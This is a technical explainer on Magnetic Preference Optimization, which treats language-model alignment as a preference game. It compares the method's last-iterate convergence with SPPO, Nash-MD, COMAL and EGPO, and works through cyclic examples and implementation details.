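# Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO): last-iterate Nash convergence for language model alignment

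## Preference games and what SPPO and Nash-MD left unsolved

Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO) trains a language model on pairwise preferences, which are judgements that one response to a prompt is better than another. Wang, Ma and colleagues introduced it in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024), which appeared at ICLR 2025. The method treats alignment as a game between two language models, in which each model's payoff is the chance that people prefer its response to the other's.

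Wang and colleagues wanted the final model to reach the equilibrium of this game, which earlier methods did not guarantee. Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) guarantees convergence only for the average of all the models that training produces, and storing that many large models takes a lot of space. Nash-MD guarantees convergence for the final model, but in a version of the game with an added penalty, which generally has a different equilibrium.

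### Cyclic preferences and the preference game

In this literature, a language model is a policy π, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The formulas omit the prompt because the same reasoning applies to each prompt separately.

The usual way to align a language model, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), runs through a score. People compare pairs of responses, developers fit a reward model that gives every response y a number r(y), and they then train the language model to produce responses with high numbers. Fitting the scores takes an assumption about how they relate to the comparisons. The common choice is the Bradley-Terry model:

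P(y ≻ y′) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′)))

Here P(y ≻ y′) is the probability that a person prefers y to y′. It is above one half exactly when r(y) exceeds r(y′), so the scores rank all responses in a single order.

Cyclic preferences break that order. If response A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, the scores would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) shows this for a similar cycle. A population can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members does. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes a case with three equally large groups. One group always prefers A to B, another B to C, and another C to A, and each group is indifferent about the remaining pairs. A randomly chosen person then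 prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A with probability 2/3 each.

The alternative is to drop the score and work with the preference probabilities directly. A preference model takes two responses and estimates P(y ≻ y′). In the preference game, each of two players picks a policy and receives the probability that its response wins:

P(π ≻ π′) = the average of P(y ≻ y′), with y drawn from π and y′ from π′

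The opponent receives 1 − P(π ≻ π′), so the payoffs add up to one and the game is constant-sum. A Nash equilibrium is a policy π that no other policy beats more than half the time. It maximizes the smallest value of P(π ≻ π′) over all opponents π′, and the minimax theorem guarantees that one exists even when preferences are cyclic.

For the cycle of A, B and C, the equilibrium gives each response a probability of one third. The example from Munos and colleagues has the same equilibrium. If the group that prefers A to B shrinks slightly in that example, a reward model gives B the top score and RLHF produces B every time, and if the group grows slightly, RLHF produces A every time. The equilibrium changes smoothly over the same range, and each probability stays near one third.

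The duality gap measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) defines it as the highest payoff any opponent can get against π minus the lowest payoff π can get against any opponent. If the strongest opponent beats π with probability w, the gap is w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1. The gap is zero exactly at an equilibrium. It is 1 for the policy that always outputs A, because C beats that policy every time.

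### Why the last policy drifts away

Mirror descent is the basic iterative method for such games. At each step it improves the policy against the current opponent while penalizing distance from the previous policy. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)), which is zero when the two distributions are equal. In self-play, where a model trains against copies of itself, the opponent is the current policy πₜ, and the step is

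πₜ₊₁ = the π that maximizes η P(π ≻ πₜ) − KL(π‖πₜ)

where η is the step size. The solution has a simple form, known as the multiplicative-weights update: multiply the probability of each response y by exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ)), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.

In the cyclic game, this update fails on the first step, for example when η = 1 and the starting policy outputs A half of the time and B and C a quarter of the time each.

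| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Win probability against the starting policy | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Policy after one step | 0.498 | 0.220 | 0.282 |

The starting policy puts too much probability on A. C beats A and B loses to A, so the step shifts probability from B to C and barely changes the probability of A. The KL divergence from the uniform equilibrium to the policy rises from 0.0566 to 0.0605, and the duality gap rises from 0.250 to 0.278. Another step moves the policy to (0.481, 0.196, 0.323) and raises the divergence to 0.0649.

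A smaller step size η slows this but does not prevent it. In this game the uniform policy wins exactly half the time against every opponent, so each step changes the divergence by log Z − η/2, where Z is the update's normalizing constant. Any policy also wins half the time against itself, so Jensen's inequality gives log Z ≥ η/2, with equality only if every response with nonzero probability does equally well against the current policy. The divergence therefore grows at every step from any starting policy that gives all three responses some probability, except the equilibrium itself.

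The average of the policies, (π₁ + … + π_T)/T, approaches the equilibrium if the step size is small enough for the length of the run. This is called average-iterate convergence. While A is common, C gains; once C is common, B gains, and then A gains again. The policy therefore circles the equilibrium, and positions on opposite sides cancel out in the average. Last-iterate convergence means that the final policy π_T itself approaches the equilibrium, and plain mirror descent lacks this property.

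### SPPO and its average

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, turned the multiplicative-weights update into a training method for language models. The ideal update is

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ))

Nobody can compute this exactly for a language model, because Z is a sum over every possible response. Taking logarithms, however, gives a separate target for each response:

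log(πₜ₊₁(y)/πₜ(y)) = η P(y ≻ πₜ) − log Z

SPPO trains the new model to hit this target by least squares, on responses from the old model. For each prompt the old model generates K responses, the preference model compares them with one another, and a response's average win probability serves as the estimate P̂(y ≻ πₜ). Wu and colleagues also replace log Z with the constant η/2. The loss is then the average of

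( log(π(y)/πₜ(y)) − η (P̂(y ≻ πₜ) − 1/2) )²

A response gains probability if it wins more than half of its comparisons, loses probability if it wins fewer, and keeps the same probability if it wins exactly half. The constant η/2 equals log Z in the limit of many samples if every comparison is a certain win or a certain loss with equal chance. In the cyclic example, log Z is 0.504 and η/2 is 0.5, so the approximation error is small.

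SPPO's convergence theorem assumes that each new model fits the ideal target exactly. With η proportional to 1/√T, the mixture of the policies from T rounds then has a duality gap of order 1/√T, so halving the gap takes four times as many rounds. The theorem does not cover the last policy, and the cyclic example shows that no such theorem could hold for this update in general. But SPPO never builds the mixture that the theorem covers, and each round starts from only the previous round's model.

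Swamy and colleagues had already published a closely related method, also called Self-Play Preference Optimization but abbreviated SPO. Their main theoretical point is that a single policy can train against itself. Because the game is symmetric, two copies of the same algorithm that start from the same policy face the same losses and remain identical, so one copy is enough. Each response's reward is the share of other samples it beats. The guarantee again applies to the average policy. If the learning algorithm has total regret R after T rounds (its shortfall against the best fixed policy in hindsight), the average of the T policies is an equilibrium to within 2R/T. Swamy and colleagues ran SPO on simulated control tasks. Wu and colleagues note that for a language model that gives one response per prompt, SPO's idealized form reduces to the same exponential update as SPPO.

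The average policy is only three numbers in a game with three responses, but it is much harder to maintain for a language model. Averaging the parameters of two neural networks does not average their output probabilities, so an exact mixture requires keeping every past model. At two bytes per parameter, a model with eight billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, and a hundred past versions take up 1.6 terabytes. Picking a stored model at random is enough to answer a prompt, but computing the probability that the mixture assigns to a response takes a pass through all of them. Zhou and colleagues consider this prohibitive, and Wang and colleagues make the same objection to SPO and SPPO.

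### Nash-MD and its penalty

Munos and colleagues avoided the average by changing the game. They add a KL penalty of strength α for moving away from a reference policy μ, typically the model as it stood before preference training:

P_α(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − α KL(π‖μ) + α KL(π′‖μ)

Each player's payoff falls as its own policy moves away from the reference policy and rises as the opponent's does. This regularized game has exactly one equilibrium. Without the penalty, the game can have many. For example, if every pair of responses ties, every policy is an equilibrium.

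Nash-MD begins each step by forming a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference,

mₜ(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ηα) · μ(y)^(ηα)

and then takes a mirror-descent step from that mixture, against that mixture:

πₜ₊₁ = the π that maximizes η P(π ≻ mₜ) − KL(π‖mₜ)

Ordinary mirror descent on the regularized game also starts from mₜ, but it uses the current policy πₜ as the opponent. According to Munos and colleagues, the known last-iterate guarantee for that version has a speed that depends on the smallest probability the reference gives to any response it can produce. For a language model that number is minute. The guarantee for Nash-MD does not depend on it. Writing π*_α for the equilibrium of the regularized game, their theorem states that

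KL(π*_α‖πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ηα) KL(π*_α‖πₜ) + 2η²

At each step, the pull towards the reference multiplies the error by 1 − ηα, and the update adds at most 2η². If the step size η falls as 2/(α(t + 2)), the error after T steps is at most 8/(α²(T + 1)). The last policy therefore converges, and training needs only the current model and the reference.

This result does not extend to the original game, where α = 0. The factor is then 1, so nothing shrinks the error, and the final bound, which has α² in its denominator, becomes infinite. A small positive α still makes the bound large. With α = 0.1 it is 800/(T + 1), and halving α quadruples it.

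The theorem also applies to a policy stored as a table, with a separate probability for every response. For a neural network, the geometric mixture over whole responses again requires a sum over all of them. Wu and colleagues note that in practice Nash-MD avoids this sum by sampling one token at a time, which only approximates the mixture. Wang and colleagues object that the approximation has no rigorous guarantee. The objection is fair but not specific to Nash-MD. Zhou and colleagues observe that most methods in this field are developed for tables and lose some of their theoretical support when applied to neural networks.

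Game theorists already had methods whose last policy reaches an equilibrium of the original game. One is optimistic gradient descent ascent, which adjusts the probabilities directly and projects them back onto a valid distribution after every step. Zhou and colleagues rule it out for language models because that projection is intractable for a neural network. The open problem was to find a method that suits a large model and whose last policy still reaches the equilibrium. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) credit Wang and colleagues, along with a 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues, with starting work on last-iterate methods for preference games in alignment.

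### Which equilibrium to aim for

The case for MPO depends on the original game being the right target. Wang and colleagues argue that the regularized equilibrium fails to reflect what people really prefer, and that a stronger penalty makes the error worse. The cyclic game supports this when the reference is the earlier starting policy, (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). With α = 1, the regularized equilibrium is about (0.487, 0.227, 0.286), hardly different from the reference, and a player who always answers C beats it 63% of the time. With α = 0.1, it is about (0.350, 0.284, 0.366), and the same player beats it 53% of the time. The error comes entirely from the lopsided reference, since with a uniform one the two games would have the same equilibrium at every α.

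All of this assumes that the payoffs are correct, but in practice they come from a trained preference model. Munos and colleagues introduced the penalty partly because such a model is more accurate on responses like those of the reference policy, and partly for cases where the solution must stay near a policy known to be safe. According to *RSPO* (2025), a paper on regularized self-play, an SPPO policy can end up far from the reference after several rounds, where a small preference model such as PairRM, with 0.4 billion parameters, may be wrong. Training then exploits the model's errors, and a penalty can limit this.

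In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) describe the goal of this stage of training as following preferences while staying close to a fixed reference policy, such as an instruction-following model. They therefore aim to compute the regularized equilibrium. Their method uses a moving anchor to stabilize training, but it also keeps the fixed reference.

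So the disagreement depends largely on how far one trusts the preference model. If the model is accurate everywhere, the penalty only pulls the policy towards the reference policy. But if it is accurate only near the reference policy, the equilibrium of the original game may reflect the model's errors, in which case reaching it more precisely has no benefit.

*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which Jiancong Xiao and Weijie Su co-wrote after MPO, examines what an equilibrium can achieve even when the preferences are exactly right. It studies the game without a penalty and assumes that no two responses tie exactly. The equilibrium of this game uses only responses from the Smith set, the smallest group of responses that all beat every response outside the group, and mixes several of them if the set has more than one member. A regularized equilibrium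 cannot guarantee this, because it gives some probability to every response that the reference policy can produce. The property requires P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) to add up to one, and Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in use do not ensure it.

Their other main result is less favorable to MPO. Suppose that 51% of people prefer one of two responses and 49% prefer the other. The equilibrium policy always gives the majority's response. The same happens whenever preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and one response has the highest score r(y), because that response beats all the others. A policy that matched the population would choose each response with probability proportional to exp(r(y)), which is 51% and 49% in this example. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth transformation of the preference probabilities, used as the payoff, can make this policy the unique equilibrium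 in general. They add that regularization "may be crucial for preference matching", but leave the analysis of regularized games to future work. This suggests that the penalty may be more than a distortion, although the regularization that achieves matching in RLHF is a modified term and may differ from the one in Nash-MD.

Cai and Zheng find that the same collapse has a practical drawback. An equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy, which is the best possible guarantee for a single response. If the user can pick the best of k responses, a suitably trained policy can guarantee a win rate of k/(k + 1), or 75% with three responses. Sampling the equilibrium policy k times cannot guarantee a win rate more than slightly above 50%, because all k samples may be the same majority favourite.

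## Magnetic mirror descent and the moving reference policy

MPO approaches the Nash equilibrium of the original game through two nested loops. The inner loop, magnetic mirror descent, solves a regularized game at a linear rate, so the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The outer loop makes that solution the new reference policy and runs the inner loop again. The outer loop is also proven to converge, but with a much weaker guarantee of speed, so the "linear convergence rate" in the paper's abstract applies only to the inner loop.

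### The update and its closed form

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, developed magnetic mirror descent for two-player zero-sum games such as poker. They call the reference policy the magnet, because every update pulls towards it. With μ as the magnet, the update in the preference game is

πₜ₊₁ = the π that maximizes P(π ≻ πₜ) − α KL(π‖μ) − (1/η) KL(π‖πₜ)

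The first term rewards winning against the current policy, the second penalizes distance from the magnet, and the third penalizes distance from the previous policy. A larger η weakens the third penalty and so allows longer steps. With α = 0, the update is plain mirror descent, whose iterates circle the equilibrium.

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing, so the derivative is the same for every response y:

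P(y ≻ πₜ) − α log(π(y)/μ(y)) − (1/η) log(π(y)/πₜ(y)) = constant

Multiplying by η and solving for π(y) gives the closed form:

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ [ πₜ(y) · μ(y)^(ηα) · exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ)) ]^(1/(1+ηα))

Nash-MD has a similar closed form, πₜ(y)^(1−ηα) · μ(y)^(ηα) · exp(η P(y ≻ mₜ)), where mₜ is its geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference.

| | Magnetic mirror descent | Nash-MD |
|---|---|---|
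| Exponent of the current policy | 1/(1+ηα) | 1 − ηα |
| Exponent of the reference policy | ηα/(1+ηα) | ηα |
| Weight of the payoff | η/(1+ηα) | η |
| Opponent | current policy πₜ | mixture mₜ |

The first three rows differ only in their step-size convention. If Nash-MD uses the step η/(1+ηα), all three match exactly, and the only difference left is the opponent. Magnetic mirror descent is therefore ordinary mirror descent on the regularized game with a rescaled step. Wang and colleagues restate this equivalence from Sokota and colleagues.

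### The linear rate and its price

Let π*_α be the equilibrium of the regularized game. Sokota and colleagues prove that if η ≤ α/L², then after k steps

KL(π*_α‖πₖ₊₁) ≤ (1/(1+ηα))^k · KL(π*_α‖π₁)

The constant L limits how fast the payoffs can change when the policies change. It is at most 1 here, because win probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

The condition on η controls the error that arises because each step responds to the opponent's old policy while the opponent is also changing. This error is at most KL(πₖ₊₁‖πₖ) + η²L² KL(πₖ₊₁‖π*_α). The penalty for leaving the previous policy cancels the first term. The pull to the magnet contributes −ηα KL(πₖ₊₁‖π*_α), which cancels the second term if η²L² ≤ ηα, or η ≤ α/L². This leaves (1+ηα) KL(π*_α‖πₖ₊₁) ≤ KL(π*_α‖πₖ), which gives the linear rate.

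With α = η = 0.2 and L = 1, the error bound for magnetic mirror descent shrinks by a factor of 1.04 per step, to about 2% of its initial value after 100 steps. Nash-MD's bound adds 2η² at each step, so with a constant step size it levels off at 2η/α, which is 2 for these settings and far more than the initial error in the cyclic example. Magnetic mirror descent's rate does not depend on the smallest probability in the reference policy, unlike the older mirror descent guarantee that Munos and colleagues wanted to avoid.

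Wang and colleagues describe this rate as much faster than the 1/√k rate of ordinary mirror descent. The faster rate applies to the regularized game, while the 1/√k rate applies to the average policy in the original game. The two methods are equivalent on the same regularized game, so the faster rate comes from the penalty.

A stronger penalty speeds up convergence but moves the solution further from the original equilibrium. At the longest permitted step, η = α/L², the error shrinks by a factor of 1 + α²/L² per step. Halving a small α therefore makes the inner loop take about four times as many steps. For the error in the solution itself, note that the regularized equilibrium satisfies π*_α(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π*_α)/α). Its duality gap in the original game is then exactly

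2α · ( the largest value of log(π*_α(y)/μ(y)) − KL(π*_α‖μ) )

The gap is at most 2α log(1/μ_min), where μ_min is the smallest probability the magnet gives to any response. A small α therefore guarantees a small gap but slows the inner loop.

### Moving the magnet

Wang and colleagues avoid having to make α small. They solve the regularized game, make its equilibrium the new magnet, solve the game again with the same α, and repeat. Any method whose last policy converges can solve each regularized game, and they name Nash-MD as an alternative.

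Let μ be the current magnet, μ′ the equilibrium of its regularized game, and π* an equilibrium of the original game. Taking logarithms of the formula for μ′, and averaging once over π* and once over μ′, gives

KL(π*‖μ) − KL(π*‖μ′) = KL(μ′‖μ) + (P(π* ≻ μ′) − 1/2)/α

Neither term on the right can be negative, because no policy beats π* more than half the time. The new magnet is therefore at least as close to π* as the old one, and strictly closer if the magnet moved. If the old magnet was an equilibrium of the original game, it does not move. This holds for every positive α.

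The magnet could get closer to the equilibrium at every update and still not converge to it if the steps became too small. Wang and colleagues rule this out by contradiction. Suppose the distance to the nearest equilibrium always stayed above some positive number b. The possible magnets would then form a closed and bounded set, on which each update reduces the distance by at least some fixed amount. After enough updates, the distance would fall below b. The proof does not give a convergence rate because the fixed amount is unknown.

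The cyclic example shows the first updates, with α = 1 and the same starting policy as before.

| | A | B | C | KL divergence from the equilibrium | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial magnet | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.0566 | 0.250 |
| After one magnet update | 0.487 | 0.227 | 0.286 | 0.0529 | 0.260 |
| After two magnet updates | 0.462 | 0.213 | 0.325 | 0.0492 | 0.250 |

The divergence falls at each update, whereas one step of plain mirror descent raised it to 0.0605. But the duality gap rises at first. The proof guarantees steady progress in KL divergence, but a magnet closer to equilibrium by that measure can still be slightly easier to beat.

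Progress is slow here because α = 1 keeps each solution near its magnet. Close to the equilibrium of this game, each magnet update multiplies the divergence by about 1/(1 + 1/(12α²)), which is 0.92 for α = 1 and 0.11 for α = 0.1. Reducing the divergence to 1% of its initial value therefore takes about 60 magnet updates with α = 1, but only about two with α = 0.1. The inner loop, in contrast, is slower when α is small. By the bound with L = 1, reducing its error to 1% takes seven steps with α = 1 and more than 460 with α = 0.1. With a moving magnet, α no longer determines where the policy ends up, only how many steps each loop needs.

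### How fast MPO approaches the original equilibrium

The outer loop converges linearly in this small game, but Wang and colleagues do not prove linear convergence in general. They prove in an appendix that the duality gap in the original game is of order 1/√N after N magnet updates. The theorem allows approximate solutions of the regularized games, provided they become more accurate as N grows.

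The 1/√N rate comes from summing the progress over N updates. Each update reduces the squared distance to π* by at least the squared length of the magnet's move. The total reduction cannot exceed the initial squared distance, so a typical move has length at most of order 1/√N. If the penalty is a squared Euclidean distance, a short move implies a small duality gap.

The proof uses this Euclidean distance, but the algorithm uses KL divergence, for which a small move in the magnet does not imply a small duality gap. Suppose a response has a probability of one in a billion and an update raises it tenfold. This moves the magnet by a KL divergence of only about 10⁻⁸, but with α = 0.2 the exact formula above gives a duality gap of about 0.92. The gap is large because the response beats the policy 96% of the time, yet the policy still almost never produces it. Language models give tiny probabilities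 to most responses, so the theorem does not establish the 1/√N rate for MPO as people run it.

Other researchers have summarized MPO's guarantee differently. In March 2025, Zhou and two colleagues listed its convergence to the original equilibrium as only asymptotic, with no bound on the number of steps. In December 2025, Zhou and both of the earlier colleagues joined Chen and others on *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, which listed about 1/δ² steps to reach a gap of δ. The later figure matches the appendix theorem, because a gap of 1/√N equals δ when N = 1/δ² and the inner steps add only a logarithmic factor.

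A fixed magnet gives the same order of 1/δ² if one chooses α proportional to δ and runs the inner loop once, which takes about 1/α² steps. This argument works with KL divergence. So the moving magnet has no proven speed advantage over a fixed magnet with a small α, but it doesn't require choosing the target accuracy in advance.

In *NashDreamer*, a paper on learning games with hidden information, Holeček and Lisý (2026) write that they know of no convergence results for magnetic mirror descent when the magnet switches. Taken literally, this overlooks MPO's basic convergence theorem, but that theorem covers only games with a single decision, while NashDreamer concerns games with many successive decisions. The theorem also requires the exact solution of each regularized game before the magnet moves, and Wang and colleagues' version with a fixed number of inner steps reaches its conclusion only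 by letting that number go to infinity. Holeček and Lisý also accept the general idea, stating that Regularized Nash Dynamics, a related method that periodically resets its reference policy, does converge to a Nash equilibrium.

### Precursors and COMAL

That method is older than MPO, whose main novelty is applying it to language models. Wang and colleagues credit the moving reference to *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2021) and *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence Algorithms in Solving Games* (Meng and colleagues, 2023). Rémi Munos co-wrote the first paper and later led the work on Nash-MD, and Linjian Meng is also an author of MPO. *Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games* (Abe and colleagues, 2024) is the source of both the practice of moving the magnet after a fixed number of steps and a lemma in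 MPO's convergence proof.

Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues independently proposed the same outer loop in *COMAL* (2026), which they had presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024. They trace both methods to Arkadi Nemirovski's conceptual prox method (2004). Their inner loop is mirror descent on the regularized game, which is equivalent to magnetic mirror descent after rescaling the step.

Liu and colleagues object that MPO's convergence proof requires solving every regularized game exactly, which would take infinitely many steps. They prove convergence with approximate solutions, as long as each round makes enough progress. This improves on MPO's result for KL divergence, but they do not mention that a theorem in MPO's appendix allows approximate solutions for Euclidean distance. Their basic convergence theorem also makes the strong assumption that some equilibrium gives positive probability to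 every response the initial policy can produce.

In a test on a cycle of three responses with win probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, SPPO moved away from the equilibrium, and INPO, which has a fixed reference, settled at the wrong point. Of the methods tested, only COMAL converged to the equilibrium, with a gap below one billionth.

A moving reference could also let a language model drift far from its starting point. Liu and colleagues used COMAL to train Qwen2.5-7B for 18 iterations, replacing the reference after every six. COMAL used INPO as its inner solver with the same penalty strength, so the main difference from plain INPO was the moving reference. COMAL's responses beat INPO's in 57.9% of comparisons, and its scores on general benchmarks such as MMLU stayed close to INPO's. The judge was the same preference model that guided training, so the win rate shows that COMAL better optimized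 for that model's preferences, but not necessarily that its responses were better for people.

### Methods with faster guarantees

EGPO, the method of Zhou and colleagues, keeps the magnet fixed but makes each update in two steps. It takes a trial step against the current policy, then returns to the starting point and takes the real step against the trial policy, which corrects for the opponent's simultaneous change. The maximum step size no longer shrinks with α, so about 1/δ steps suffice to reach a gap of δ, compared with about 1/δ² for magnetic mirror descent. Zhou and colleagues also prove that random noise in the payoff estimates adds a fixed error but does not slow convergence.

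But EGPO's proof requires η ≤ 1/(α + 2|Y| + 1), where |Y| is the number of possible responses. For a gap of 0.01 with three responses, Zhou and colleagues' formula gives α ≈ 0.0023. Reducing the error bound by a factor of 2.7 then takes about 3,100 steps, compared with roughly 190,000 for magnetic mirror descent with the same α. With 10,000 responses, EGPO is slower, taking about 74 million steps compared with 14 million for magnetic mirror descent. Language models have vastly more possible responses than that, so EGPO's theorem does not show an advantage for them, though EGPO may still be fast in practice.

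Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, also object that guarantees based on a small fixed penalty require knowing the length of the run in advance and cover only its final step. By that standard, any method whose average converges could count as last-iterate by outputting that average at the end. Gradually reducing the penalty avoids this problem, but the proven convergence rate then slows to about T^(−1/4) after T steps.

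Optimistic multiplicative weights needs no penalty. It counts the most recent payoffs twice, as a forecast of the next ones. Chen and colleagues prove that, after an initial phase, its last policy converges linearly to an equilibrium of the original game if some equilibrium gives every response positive probability. This condition fails if even one response loses to all others, and a language model can produce many such responses. Even when the condition holds, the guaranteed rate depends on the cube of the smallest equilibrium probability. For 1,000 responses, that cube is at most one in a billion. Cai and colleagues note that without such conditions, the last policy can converge arbitrarily slowly.

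The table compares these guarantees, omitting logarithmic factors except in the last row. It also includes ONPO (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which uses optimistic mirror descent. The figures for ONPO come from Zhou and colleagues.

| Method | Policy that converges | Error in the regularized game | Steps to a gap of δ in the original game | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Average | No bound | 1/δ² | Needs a mixture of all past models |
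| Nash-MD | Last | 8/(α²(T+1)) after T steps | No bound | Solves only the regularized game |
| MPO | Last | Shrinks by 1/(1+ηα) per step | 1/δ² | Proof for the original game uses Euclidean distance |
| ONPO | Average | No bound | 1/δ | Needs a mixture of all past models |
| EGPO | Last | Shrinks by 1−ηα per step | 1/δ | Step size depends on the number of responses |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Last | Not applicable | log(1/δ) after an initial phase | Some equilibrium must use every response |

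## How MPO is run on a language model

A language model has too many possible responses for exact updates, so MPO replaces each exact update with reinforcement learning on sampled responses. The model generates responses, a preference model scores them, and gradient steps make the higher-scoring ones more likely.

MPO is more complex to run than direct methods such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on a fixed dataset of preferred and rejected responses. Unlike DPO, MPO needs a separate scoring model and has to generate responses during training, so it resembles standard RLHF with a preference model in place of the reward model.

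Wang and colleagues trained two preference models on mixtures of public preference data, starting from instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. They tested both on RewardBench, where a model must pick the better of two responses. The smaller model was right in 81.4% of safety comparisons but only 42.3% of hard chat comparisons, which is worse than guessing. The larger model was right in 90.4% of safety comparisons and 66.7% of hard chat comparisons.

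### The training loop

Training starts from a model that has already learned to follow instructions from example responses. A stored copy of it serves as both the magnet μ and the opponent. The loop then runs as follows:

1. For each prompt in a batch, the current policy generates a response y and the stored opponent generates a response y′.
2. The preference model estimates P(y ≻ y′), which becomes the reward for y.
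3. Subtracting a baseline from the reward gives the advantage, a measure of how much better y did than expected.
4. The policy takes m gradient steps on the objective below.
5. After every T_k iterations, a copy of the current policy replaces both the opponent and the magnet.

The objective for the update from policy πₖ is to maximize

(average advantage of π's responses) − α KL(π‖μ) − (1/η) KL(π‖πₖ)

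MPO updates the model with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method that raises the probability of each sampled token in proportion to its advantage. The baseline comes from ReMax. The model generates one more response by always choosing the most likely token, and the reward of that response is the baseline. A sampled response gains probability if it does better against the opponent than the baseline response does. Subtracting the baseline reduces noise in the gradient without changing its average. MPO has to generate three responses per prompt, but it doesn't have to train a critic, the second network that PPO, the usual RLHF algorithm, uses to predict rewards.

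The pseudocode gives the win probability as a reward at every token, then credits each token with the sum of the rewards from that token onward, discounted by a factor γ. If this is implemented as written with γ = 1, the first token of a 200-token response is credited with 200 times the win probability, which would favor long responses. Implementations usually give the reward once, at the end of the response, and only that version matches the payoff of the preference game.

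To estimate each KL penalty, MPO computes the KL divergence between the two models' full next-token distributions at each position in the response and adds up the results. Averaged over responses from π, this sum equals the KL divergence between the models' distributions over whole responses, so MPO doesn't have to sum over every possible response.

The step size follows the schedule η = 1 − k/T_k. For η to stay positive, k has to restart with each new magnet. In each round, η falls from near 1 to 0, so the policy moves less and less before it is copied as the next magnet. The convergence theorem requires η ≤ α/L². With α = 0.2 and L = 1, this limit is 0.2, which the schedule meets only in the last fifth of each round.

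Wang and colleagues used these settings, with Gemma-2B for the two safety datasets and mainly Llama-3-8B for the general prompts:

| | PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | HH-Harmless (safety) | General prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds of self-play | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Penalty strength α | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Gradient steps per batch m | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Discount factor γ | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
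| Maximum length in tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

MPO uses the same model as both the opponent and the magnet, so it stores only one policy besides the one being trained, however many rounds training lasts. Standard RLHF also stores a reference policy, so MPO needs no more memory than standard RLHF.

### The frozen opponent

An important difference between the algorithm and the theorem is the opponent. In magnetic mirror descent, the opponent is always the current policy, so it changes at every step, whereas MPO's training loop keeps the opponent fixed at the magnet until the current policy is next copied into it. Wang and colleagues draw the opponent's response from the magnet in both their practical update and their pseudocode.

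This changes what each round computes. With the opponent fixed at μ, the policy that maximizes P(π ≻ μ) − α KL(π‖μ) is

π′(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ μ)/α)

The penalty for leaving the previous policy does not affect this solution, because it vanishes once the policy stops changing. Zhou and colleagues give the same formula for the best response to any fixed opponent. The frozen version uses the old policy as that opponent, so it finds the best penalized response to the old policy. The equilibrium that the theorem requires has the same form, but with π′ itself as the opponent.

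At the start of a round, μ is the current policy π, so solving the round exactly gives π′ ∝ π · exp(P(· ≻ π)/α), which is SPPO's idealized update with step size 1/α. Wang and colleagues do not say this, but it follows from their update rule and pseudocode. When each round is solved exactly, the algorithm therefore loses the last-iterate guarantee that distinguishes MPO from SPPO.

The cyclic example shows the difference, with α = 0.2 and the same starting policy of (0.5, 0.25, 0.25).

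| | KL divergence from equilibrium, moving opponent | KL divergence from equilibrium, frozen opponent | Duality gap, moving opponent | Duality gap, frozen opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| After one round | 0.019 | 0.153 | 0.138 | 0.333 |
| After two rounds | 0.006 | 0.415 | 0.071 | 0.586 |
| After three rounds | 0.002 | 0.689 | 0.050 | 0.667 |

The policy approaches the equilibrium when its opponent is moving, but gets further from it in every round when the opponent is frozen. After three rounds against a frozen opponent, the policy outputs C 69% of the time and A 2% of the time.

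Stopping a round early makes the drift smaller but does not reverse it. If every update is exact, the policy partway through a round is proportional to μ(y) · exp((1 − s) P(y ≻ μ)/α), where s falls from 1 towards 0 during the round. This is still SPPO's update with a smaller step, and in the cyclic game that update moves away from the equilibrium at any step size.

Wang and colleagues state their result for a fixed number of inner steps with the opponent frozen, but their proof reuses the argument for a moving opponent, so it does not establish the result. Freezing the opponent does make each round easier to solve, because the target no longer shifts. Exact updates then converge for any positive η, so the large early steps in the schedule do not prevent convergence.

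It is harder to say how much this matters for language models. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and one response has the highest score, that response also has the highest win probability against every opponent. Its probability rises relative to every other response's in each round, and the last policy converges to it even with a frozen opponent. The drift requires cyclic preferences, and it is unclear how common these are among the responses a model produces. The experiments also ran for only three or four rounds, and a few gradient steps with a low learning rate may cover only a small part of the distance to each round's solution, so any drift might not be visible. The code could also differ from the pseudocode. It was unpublished when Zhou and colleagues obtained it from the developers for their own tests.

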